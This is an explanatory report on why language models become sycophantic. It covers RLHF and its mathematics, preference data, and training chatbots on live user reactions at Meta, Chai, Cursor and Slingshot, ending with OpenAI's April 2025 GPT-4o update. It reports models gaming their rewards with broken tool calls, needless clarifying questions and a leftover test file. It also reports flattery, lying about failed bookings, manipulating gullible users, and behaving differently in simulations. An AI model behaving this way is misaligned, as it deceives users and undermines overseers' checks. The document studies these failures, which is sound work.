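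Money can also influence which questions researchers ask. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023) that almost 70% of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos found in *A Narrowing of AI Research?* (2020) that companies studied a narrower range of subjects than universities did. Companies also favoured methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on the social and ethical implications of AI.

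These findings fit the rise in corporate authorship that Birhane's team found among influential papers. They don't isolate the influence of advertising, because "industry" includes companies such as IBM and Nvidia, which make their money elsewhere. Companies may also concentrate on data-hungry methods because those methods work well and few universities can afford them. An advertising company has an extra reason to favor these methods, since it already owns the data and the machines, but the studies can't show how much this matters.

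### Labs with other founders and other customers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe its early staff as machine learning experts who cared deeply about safety. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. Investors rather than advertisers paid for most of both companies' growth.

Their customers are different as well. In 2026 The Next Web's *Three more senior executives leave OpenAI* reported that businesses provided more than 40% of OpenAI's revenue and would probably provide as much as consumers by the end of the year. OpenAI (2026) reported more than two million business customers in August, twice as many as a year earlier. A company that pays for an assistant to write software wants it to finish the job and has no reason to want its employees to spend longer chatting with it.

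Subscriptions from individuals don't remove the incentive to keep people attached, however. Replika, an app built on OpenAI's technology, let people create AI companions and could make money from users' attachment without showing ads. When it began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's staff argued about the risks, and the two companies eventually stopped working together, before ChatGPT existed.

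### What a career history can prove

A person's previous job shows what they had a chance to learn, but not whether they used it. A model's behaviour depends on its training data and objectives, which many people influence. Founders of safety-minded labs have also worked at advertising companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worked at Baidu, China's largest search engine, and then at Google before joining OpenAI. The 630 former Meta employees are not proof of an advertising culture, since the same reasoning would apply to Amodei.

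OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. Simo hadn't started work there and Raji was still running Statsig, so neither can have caused it. Weil had joined in 2024, so the dates don't rule him out, but working at the company is not evidence that he was involved in the update.

According to The Decoder's summary, engagement metrics had begun to take precedence in post-training, even though OpenAI meant to keep research separate from the rest of the business. This claim comes from press reporting, but it concerns the models more directly than employment histories do. If internal records identified the metric and the training run, researchers could train one version of a model with the metric and another without it, then compare their behavior. They would also need to explain why flattery appears in models from labs with quite different origins. Anthropic had built a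 test for sycophancy by 2022, before Turley's team began counting ChatGPT's users.

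## Preference learning in language models and its links to click data

A model trained on people's choices between answers can learn to flatter, whichever lab trains it. Even if those people only slightly prefer answers that agree with them, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can make the model agree almost all the time.

### From paired answers to a reward

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes an early OpenAI project that used the method to summarize Reddit posts. The researchers started with a language model that imitated summaries written by people. They generated several summaries of each post and showed pairs to paid workers, who picked the better one. The finished dataset contained more than 64,000 comparisons.

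The reward model learned from those choices to give each summary a score, r. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

This is the same curve that ad systems use to predict clicks, with the gap between two scores in place of the total z. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. In chess, the gap between two players' ratings similarly predicts how often the stronger one will win.

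In the last step, reinforcement learning makes high-scoring summaries more likely. The researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

training reward = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the post and y is the summary. π is the probability that the model being trained would write that summary, and π₀ is the original model's probability. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. If a summary becomes ten times as likely as it was under the original model, the penalty is 2.3β. The penalty makes the model less likely to give the same answer to every post, and it keeps the output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to score.

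Workers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this method to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large that had learned only by imitation.

### How a mild taste becomes a habit

If training goes as far as the penalty allows, the final model has a simple form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use as the starting point for their analysis:

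π\*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)

In words, training multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a mediocre poem, and the original model gives a flattering answer half the time and a frank one otherwise. If raters pick the flattering answer 60% of the time, the gap between the two answers' scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405. If β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58. The trained model then gives the flattering answer 98% of the time, even though raters chose the frank answer 40% of the time.

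A stronger penalty weakens the effect. With β at 0.2 the model would flatter 88% of the time, and with β at 1 it would match the raters' 60%. The result also depends on how often the model flattered before training. At β = 0.1, a model that started at 10% would reach 87%, but one that started at 0.1% would reach only about 5%.

The example assumes that the two answers differ in nothing but flattery and that training reaches its mathematical optimum, which real training only approximates. Many developers now use direct preference optimization, which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. Lambert explains that this method solves the same optimization problem, so the same arithmetic applies.

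Raters can also favour agreement in most pairs without making the model more sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues show that, under light training, the direction of the change depends on the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. Given ten pairs of answers to one question, raters might choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs, but only 2% of the time in the tenth because it is reckless. The average log-odds would then be just below zero, so training would push the model very slightly towards correcting the user.

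### Optimizing too hard

Unlike the reward model in the poem example, which had learned the raters' taste exactly, real reward models make mistakes, and training a language model tends to favor outputs that exploit them. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarizers with weaker and weaker penalties, then asked people to judge the results. Quality rose at first and then fell, until the summaries that the reward model scored highest were the ones people liked least. Training for a high score on ROUGE, an older automatic measure of how much a summary overlaps with a reference, produced the same pattern, except that quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

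In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured this "over-optimization" in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of tests they wanted, so they used one large reward model in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimized against those. When they generated many answers and kept the one that a small model scored highest, the true score followed

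true score = d(a − bd)

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. If a is 1 and b is 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to zero when d is 10. With reinforcement learning, the curve had a slightly different shape but also rose and then fell. Larger reward models and more comparisons improved the results, although more comparisons can't correct the raters' taste.

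Later work has found other ways the scores can go wrong. According to Shapira and colleagues, heavy optimization depends on the few answers with the highest scores, so a model could become less sycophantic under light training but more sycophantic under heavy training. In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) found that the scores can also mislead when raters choose among four answers instead of two. Suppose 70% of raters like detailed answers and 30% like short ones, and they choose among three detailed answers and one short one. The detailed answers split their supporters and get about 23% each, so the short one wins with 30%. The standard method then gives short answers the higher score, even though most raters prefer detailed ones. Comparing answers in pairs avoids this failure.

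In 2026, Lambert still described over-optimization as inevitable with reward models. Training on problems with checkable answers avoids some of this difficulty, but opinions of a poem can't be checked that way.

### Two routes to learning from choices

Search engines learned from pairwise choices long before chatbots did. Earlier ranking methods relied on experts to judge which pages were relevant, which was difficult and expensive. Joachims (2002) used the search engine's own logs instead. A click by itself is weak evidence of quality, because people mostly look at the top of the list. But someone who skips the second result and clicks on the third probably preferred the third. Joachims used pairs like this to train an algorithm, Ranking SVM, to score the preferred page higher. Ranking SVM became widely used, according to an award citation quoted in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough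 Data* (2015), a summary of the 2002 paper.

In 2009 Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims extended the idea with "dueling bandits". Such a system repeatedly compares two ranking methods on live searches and learns from which one wins. It tries to find the best method while limiting how many bad results users see.

RLHF came from research on games and AI safety. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train programs for tasks whose goals are hard to write down, such as scrambling an egg. Contractors needed only three to five seconds to choose between two short clips of a program's behavior, and a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of this feedback.

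The two histories are linked. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as earlier work by a French team, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag. In *APRIL* (2012), the French team wanted to train robots using an expert's rankings of their behaviour. They cited Joachims for RankSVM, the search algorithm they used to learn from those rankings. They also adapted a method from online recommendation research to choose what to ask the expert. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks and the Bradley-Terry formula instead, so RankSVM did not carry over into RLHF.

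Stiennon and colleagues acknowledged a more direct influence. They wrote that their approach to reward modelling had been developed in research on "learning to rank", and they cited Joachims's work on clicks as one of its applications. They credited a way of learning from comparisons, which other researchers had also applied to explicit ratings.

Much of the remaining resemblance is shared mathematics. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their formula in 1952, half a century before Joachims's paper. Lambert and colleagues trace the effort to quantify preferences back through the philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1931 to the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662. Their history gives search engines almost no role, but this is only weak evidence that search research was not the original source, because they wrote it to expose assumptions in RLHF, not to settle who borrowed from whom. The formula's date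 is much stronger evidence.

Stiennon and colleagues cited YouTube's promotion of click-bait as an example of what goes wrong when software optimizes a rough proxy, and they hoped that learning from human preferences would help. RLHF's links to click data do not suggest that its inventors also adopted the aim of winning clicks.

### Paid raters and written guidelines

Unlike a click log, the data in the summarization project came from people hired to judge summaries. Stiennon and colleagues recruited them through a freelancing site and two labelling companies, gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their judgments. Raters in an earlier project had shown the need for this supervision by favouring summaries that the researchers considered fairly poor. With the extra supervision, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often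 as researchers agreed with one another (73%).

Paid raters' comparisons of summaries protect against click-bait better than click data does. People click on headlines out of curiosity, but a rater applies someone else's definition of quality and can mark down a summary that is enticing but false. However, "Learning to summarize from human feedback" needed thousands of hours of labour for its 64,000 comparisons. Raters, like the paid judges of search results, also may not know what the person asking wanted.

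Written guidelines don't remove raters' personal tastes. Lambert and colleagues ask whether raters follow their instructions or their own values, and whether judging answers all day changes what they like. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that strain on raters affects what they reward, whether or not an answer agrees with the user.

Lambert and colleagues also warn against inferring preferences from signals such as closing a tab or repeating a question. Developers who train reward models on live users' reactions lose some of the protection that paid raters provide.

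### Do people's choices reward agreement?

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in all five of the AI assistants they tested. In existing preference data, they also found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. This made human preferences a plausible cause of sycophancy, but it didn't show how much of the sycophancy those preferences explained.

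Shapira and colleagues looked for the same bias in reward models. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, and generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the rest, where it favoured correction.

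The largest recent study of the human choices themselves comes from Meta. One of the study's researchers, Smitha Milli, also led the 2023 audit of Twitter's algorithm. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far each response validated the user in three public datasets. HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, contains paid workers' choices. Chatbot Arena contains votes by visitors to a website that compares chatbots. Community Alignment contains the choices of people in five countries and was designed to capture diverse values.

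| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this preference weak and note that it was often strongest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. They conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement.

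However, a weak preference was enough in the poem example. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, close to the example's 60%. At β = 0.1, that would turn even odds into more than 30 to 1, while Community Alignment's 52% would give less than 3 to 1. These odds are only illustrative, because the more agreeable answer may have won for some other reason, such as being correct. But they show that a seemingly small difference between datasets can matter a great deal after training.

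Sycophancy can have sources other than human choices, so a lab could replace its human raters and still end up with a model that agrees too much. Developers increasingly use language models as judges, with written criteria such as "supportiveness" or "empathy". Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy and used them as criteria to train a small model. Criteria that emphasized these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that played them down. Values picked at random raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. Across 14 finished models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points without further training.

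### Effects on users, and the risk of penalizing tact

*Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) summarizes research by Myra Cheng and colleagues on how sycophancy affects people who ask for personal advice. Leading models endorsed users' actions far more often than other people did. In experiments, sycophantic advice made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a relationship after a quarrel. Yet participants rated the sycophantic models as better and trusted them more. A company that trained a model on those ratings would be rewarding the harmful advice.

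Tests of this kind need a clear definition of sycophancy, because a tactful answer can look like a servile one. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, studied Reddit posts in which people described a conflict and asked whether they were in the wrong. The researchers scored replies that said the poster was in the wrong for "social sycophancy", using existing measures of validation, positivity, indirectness and acceptance of the user's framing. They also scored these replies for receptiveness, which means showing an understanding of another person's view while remaining free to disagree. The two scores were strongly correlated (r = 0.64).

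The researchers then had a language model rewrite human replies to be more receptive. The rewriting left the verdict unchanged in 97.9% of cases but sharply raised the sycophancy scores. In a preregistered experiment, 200 people compared original replies with receptive versions. They rated the rewritten human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale, and the rewritten AI replies 0.13 points higher. They also thought the person asking would be more likely to listen to the rewritten replies. The same general pattern held among participants who thought that person was in the wrong.

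This is a serious objection to tests that count warmth or validation as sycophancy. A developer who trained a model against such a test might only make it ruder. The objection is weaker against the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, which measured whether a reply endorsed what the user had done. "I can see why you were hurt, but you should apologize" is receptive without endorsing the user's actions. Still, Isley and colleagues found that telling a model to be receptive could make it more deferential, and that having the model settle on its own judgment first avoided this.

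Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to reduce endorsement itself through training. In their method, a model simulates the other people affected by a conflict and predicts which replies each of them would find unacceptable. The method then trains the model to prefer replies that none of them would reject. Endorsement of plans to cause harm fell from 34.4% to 3.4%. Where a crowd had judged the user to be in the wrong, the share of replies siding with the user fell from 75.0% to 34.1%.

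Another option is to change who does the rating. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they made the mistake that the answer should correct. They didn't test this, and the evidence from Bhattacharjee and colleagues is mixed. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters, who were real users, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points, compared with 3.4 points for HH-RLHF's workers, who were asked to choose as if they had written the requests. Across all subjects, though, the voters' preference for agreement was slightly weaker than the workers'.

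## Training chatbots on live user reactions

A company with a popular chatbot can record how users react to its answers and train the next version on those reactions, much as ad systems train on clicks. It then doesn't have to pay raters to judge the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta tried this with its chatbot, Meta AI.

### Hearts as a reward

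Users of Meta AI can give a reply a heart by holding a finger on it, but only about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers also considered thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and chose hearts partly because they best predicted which users would come back. Users who gave hearts to a 10-percentage-point higher share of replies on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, but it doesn't show that earning more hearts brings people back, because people who already like chatbots may both give more hearts and return more often.

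The researchers then trained a reward model to predict hearts, using a million examples. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten earlier versions of the chatbot also had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live A/B tests. However, it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also tended to give justified refusals lower scores, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request.

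Finally, the researchers trained three versions of the chatbot. All three used a weight of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, both scored by reward models trained on expert ratings. The weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Measure | Hearts weight 0 | Hearts weight 0.1 | Hearts weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
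| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million replies to 1,097 and 1,280. The smaller gain is barely distinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user can give many hearts.

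The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but did not get longer. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The model also learned to say goodbye. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people often use hearts to close a pleasant conversation. The version with the highest weight on hearts overused phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" and repeatedly said goodbye to one user who typed gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

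The needless goodbyes were an odd result, because hearts were chosen as a signal for their correlation with return visits. Rewarding an app directly for keeping people talking would discourage goodbyes, and some companion apps plead with users who try to leave. The goodbyes may be partly due to how Meta combined its goals. Each reward model scored its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model didn't directly penalize a needless goodbye in the conversations scored for hearts. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only where the helpfulness score is also high.

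Han and colleagues write that their approach "draws inspiration from" recommender systems' long history of learning from implicit signals, and they cite YouTube's watch-time system and Facebook's recommendation model. The paper therefore documents that their method borrowed its training signal, as well as its mathematics, from recommender systems.

### Users or raters as the authority

Han and colleagues defend the method by arguing that paid raters follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from users'. A chatbot exists to serve its users, so their reactions should count for more. This argument has merit, and it also favours clicks over paid judges of search results. But the users who give hearts are a small and probably unusual group, and they can't reward accuracy they can't check. Han and colleagues call hearts a practical proxy and don't claim to measure satisfaction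 directly.

People also say what they want in words. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) analysed a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations. In about 26.5% of their messages, users retried an earlier request and added feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint, while only 1.25% of messages expressed praise. In one of the paper's methods, a model uses the user's follow-up to rewrite its unsatisfactory answer, and is then trained to prefer the rewrite to the original. The researchers discard rewrites that score worse than the originals.

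*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method for training a chatbot on users' replies without a separate reward score. If a user complains "I said YES or NO only", the model recalculates how likely each word of its answer would have been if it had seen the complaint first. Training then reinforces the words that became more likely and discourages those that became less likely. The method raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, using simulated users who pointed out which step of a mathematical solution was wrong.

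Different signals can suggest very different user preferences. Jin and colleagues used a language model to infer the preferences of 5,000 users from their past conversations. The inferred preference was a serious, formal tone for 84.5% of users and a casual, friendly one for 4.9%. Training on heart reactions made Meta's chatbot more cheerful. The two groups used different products, but a developer who trains on hearts and one who trains on corrections could both truthfully say they had listened to users.

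Training a chatbot on user reactions also lets people with bad intentions influence it. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that users with no special access could spread false information to everyone else through a small amount of malicious feedback. Paid raters can be dishonest too, but their employer knows who they are.

### Longer conversations and return visits at Chai

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters, had already tried training on engagement in 2023. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the researchers trained reward models on users' behaviour. The app generated four replies and showed the one the reward model scored highest, leaving the underlying chatbot unchanged. In a thirty-day A/B test, the researchers compared three prediction targets for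 the reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

In other tests, Chai increased conversation length by up to 70%. But of the three targets in this test, the one that produced the longest conversations brought back the fewest people. Conversation length was therefore a weak proxy even for Chai's own commercial goal. Someone may keep typing because the chatbot keeps misunderstanding them, whereas asking for another reply is a fairly clear complaint. Irvine and colleagues took longer conversations and return visits as signs of enjoyment, and didn't test whether users were better off.

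### Cursor's coding models

Cursor makes an editor for writing software, and its users react to the work a model does more than to its company. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe how it trained Tab, a feature that suggests the next piece of code as a programmer types. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its reward, a suggestion earns 0.75 if the programmer accepts it and −0.25 if not, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

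0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore gains from making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The resulting version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before, with fewer interruptions. An engagement target that counted only acceptances would not have rewarded the model for withholding suggestions.

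In 2026 Cursor extended live training to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor trained Composer 2 with reinforcement learning in simulations of real coding sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the additional live training in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it. Cursor releases the new version if the tests show no serious decline.

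In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. Cursor published these modest gains without sample sizes or margins of error.

The model also learned two ways to game its reward. Composer works by calling tools, for instance to read a file or run a command, and Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid tool call. Training therefore penalized failed attempts but not broken calls, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures. Part of the reward also depended on the quality of the model's edits, and the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and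 changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more opportunities to cheat but makes cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but people trying to finish a job will notice that it isn't done. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who led research on Composer 2, gave another reason to use real sessions. He said that models can sometimes tell when they are in a simulation and try tricks there that they don't use with real users.

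The first argument holds only if users can see the failure and the reward reflects their displeasure. Cursor caught the needless questions through its own monitoring, although users had presumably been answering them for some time. At Meta, heart reactions increased while the chatbot said goodbye too often, and researchers found the problem by reading replies. Live training also can't build a model from nothing. Cassano pointed out that people won't use a bad model, so they won't provide the feedback to improve it.

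### Learning to target a few users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what could happen when users can't see the failure or don't object to it. A second language model played the users, since experimenting on real people would have been costly and ethically difficult. The model in training was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, it held conversations, received the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and was trained on the results. The researchers prepared about 128,000 opening situations of four kinds.

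| Situation | What earned good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful | Support for the plan | To encourage it |
| A user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| A user is unsure about a harmful step, such as trying smoking | The user taking the step and enjoying it at first | To leave out the drawbacks |
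| A user asks a political question | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy-style chats, the researchers then made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that these users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to give them that encouragement while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A hypothetical example shows why training favours treating gameable users differently. Suppose 2% of users are gameable and approve of encouragement 90% of the time and honest advice 20% of the time, while the other 98% do the reverse. Giving everyone honest advice gets 88.6% approval, and giving everyone encouragement gets 21.4%. A model that gives each group what it likes gets 90%. Compared with honest advice for everyone, the company would see approval rise by 1.4 points, but the average wouldn't show that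 the whole gain came from gameable users.

Standard tests didn't detect it either. When 2% of users were gameable, the model's scores for sycophancy and toxic language were no worse than before training. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some cases. In the booking task, filtering stopped the lies, but the chatbot then learned to nudge users away from booking, which is harder to spot. When the researchers asked a model trained on the therapy-style chats to write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

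Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way because a model usually has no information about the person rating its answer. It can learn what pleases raters on average, but it can't identify the gullible ones. A chatbot's users, by contrast, describe themselves as they talk, which can help the model identify those who are gullible.

The results show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but they don't measure how often it does so in real products. The researchers wrote the simulated users' character into the conversations, often making them outright gullible or dependent, although the effect persisted when the explicit description was removed. They also acknowledge that the scenario in which users enjoy harmful choices is unrealistic. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same problems.

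### A mental health chatbot trained to bring users back

Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot called Ash, has since worked on the same problem with simulated and real users. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make 39 predictions about a user's later behaviour, such as whether the user would agree with the chatbot, gain an insight, complain or return after several days. Some predictions covered the same behaviour over different periods. The researchers then tried different combinations of these predictions as rewards in simulated conversations.

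Rewarding agreement alone raised predicted retention almost as much as the mixture Zhu and colleagues preferred, which used 26 of the predictions. Signs of distress also fell, but the simulated users were writing shorter messages, and the researchers concluded that they were confiding less rather than feeling better. Rewarding long messages produced more distress and rumination. The mixture produced no significant change in distress.

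The researchers trained a new version of Ash with the mixture and tested it for three weeks on about 6,700 people, while a similar number used the existing version. They didn't try the harmful rewards on real users. With the new version, retention rose by 2.15 percentage points after one day and 2.60 points after a week. Users also showed more insight, more appreciation and more agreement with the chatbot.

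This is evidence that a company can screen for some failures before release, but weaker evidence that users benefited, because the system had optimized for these same behaviours and the researchers didn't measure symptoms of depression in the test. They also warn that a company could use the same tools purely to maximize engagement. A reward that works for choosing among finished replies, as Chai did, may fail when used to train a model. When the researchers used reinforcement learning on the mixture in simulation, the average reply grew from 116 words to 253 without adding much content.

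### Rewards that the system can change

All these methods treat a user's reaction as a measurement of what the user wants. A chatbot that talks to someone every day may also change what that person wants, and therefore the measurement. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem mathematically. Micah Carroll had also worked on the audit of Twitter's feed and on the simulated-user experiments, so concern about influencing users passed from recommender systems to chatbots along with the training methods.

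In ordinary reinforcement learning, a fixed function R scores every action. Carroll and colleagues let the function depend on the person's state of mind, θ, which can change from one step to the next. A system that trains on reactions as they arrive maximizes

total reward = R(action 1, judged by θ₁) + R(action 2, judged by θ₂) + …

The system's actions affect the later values of θ, so it can raise the total by pleasing the person or by making them easier to please. In the paper's example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one earns the system −100 points but turns him into a believer, and each one after that earns +100. The running total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three. A system that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore convert Bob, and he will react with satisfaction to each later one.

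Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would protect him here, but it has a drawback. If he was already a believer when the system learned his preferences, the system would act to keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this "lock-in".

Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't solve the problem either. A system that considers only the next reaction won't convert Bob, because it loses 100 points for the first conspiracy theory. But it will choose clickbait, because it ignores the loss of trust that follows. A system that plans further ahead will avoid clickbait, but it can also use slower kinds of persuasion. The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds that each either allows undesirable influence or is so restrictive that the best action is often to do nothing.

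People sometimes want to be influenced. A good teacher changes what pupils enjoy, and someone may see a therapist to change what they want. The paper's strictest objective allows influence only if every version of the person, before and after the influence, would prefer it to having no system. In Bob's case, only inaction passes that test. The mathematics can't determine which version of a person should decide, and it provides no estimate of how much today's chatbots change people.

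### When live reactions are safer

Live feedback is safer when something besides the user's opinion shows whether a task succeeded. In the booking experiment, users gave good feedback for a lie because they couldn't see the error, but the booking system had a record of it. A reward based on confirmed tickets would not have rewarded the lie. Cursor's count of edits that stay in a user's code is a similar but looser check, because programmers have a reason to remove code that doesn't work.

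Models can cheat even on tasks whose results can be checked. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated exercises in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature and software tests judged the result. In one case, the model found a leftover file and used it to work out part of the deleted code. Cursor's monitoring tools caught this because there was a right way to do the task and a record of what the model had done. There is no such standard for comforting a lonely person, so too much comfort is harder to recognize as a fault.

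It also helps if the reward doesn't depend on the user's mood. A heart reaction depends on it almost entirely. Cursor's measure of dissatisfied follow-ups partly depends on it, because a model could reduce complaints by writing better code or by describing bad code more soothingly. Corrections also vary in how much they depend on mood. "You missed my third question" identifies a fault anyone can check, while "be more positive about my plan" may be a request for flattery. OpenAI trained its April 2025 update to GPT-4o partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, and a thumbs-up can mean either that an answer was right or that it was pleasant.

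Programming often meets both conditions, but companionship and relationship advice, where Meta saw the largest rise in heart reactions, usually meet neither. In those areas, a developer can still use hearts and complaints to find conversations worth reviewing carefully, without using them as the reward.

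## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI trained a new version of ChatGPT partly on users' reactions, tested it on users and released it because they liked it. Within days the company began withdrawing it because it flattered people. OpenAI reviewed what went wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release. The other main source is the *New York Times* investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, some with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously.

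### A new reward from the thumbs buttons

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI updated its personality and helpfulness every few months. For each update, staff tested many small training changes separately, then combined them in a single model. The training included reinforcement learning with several reward signals, which scored answers on criteria such as correctness, safety and whether users liked them. The weight of each signal helped determine how the model behaved.

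The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened "our primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI did not explain what the primary signal measured.

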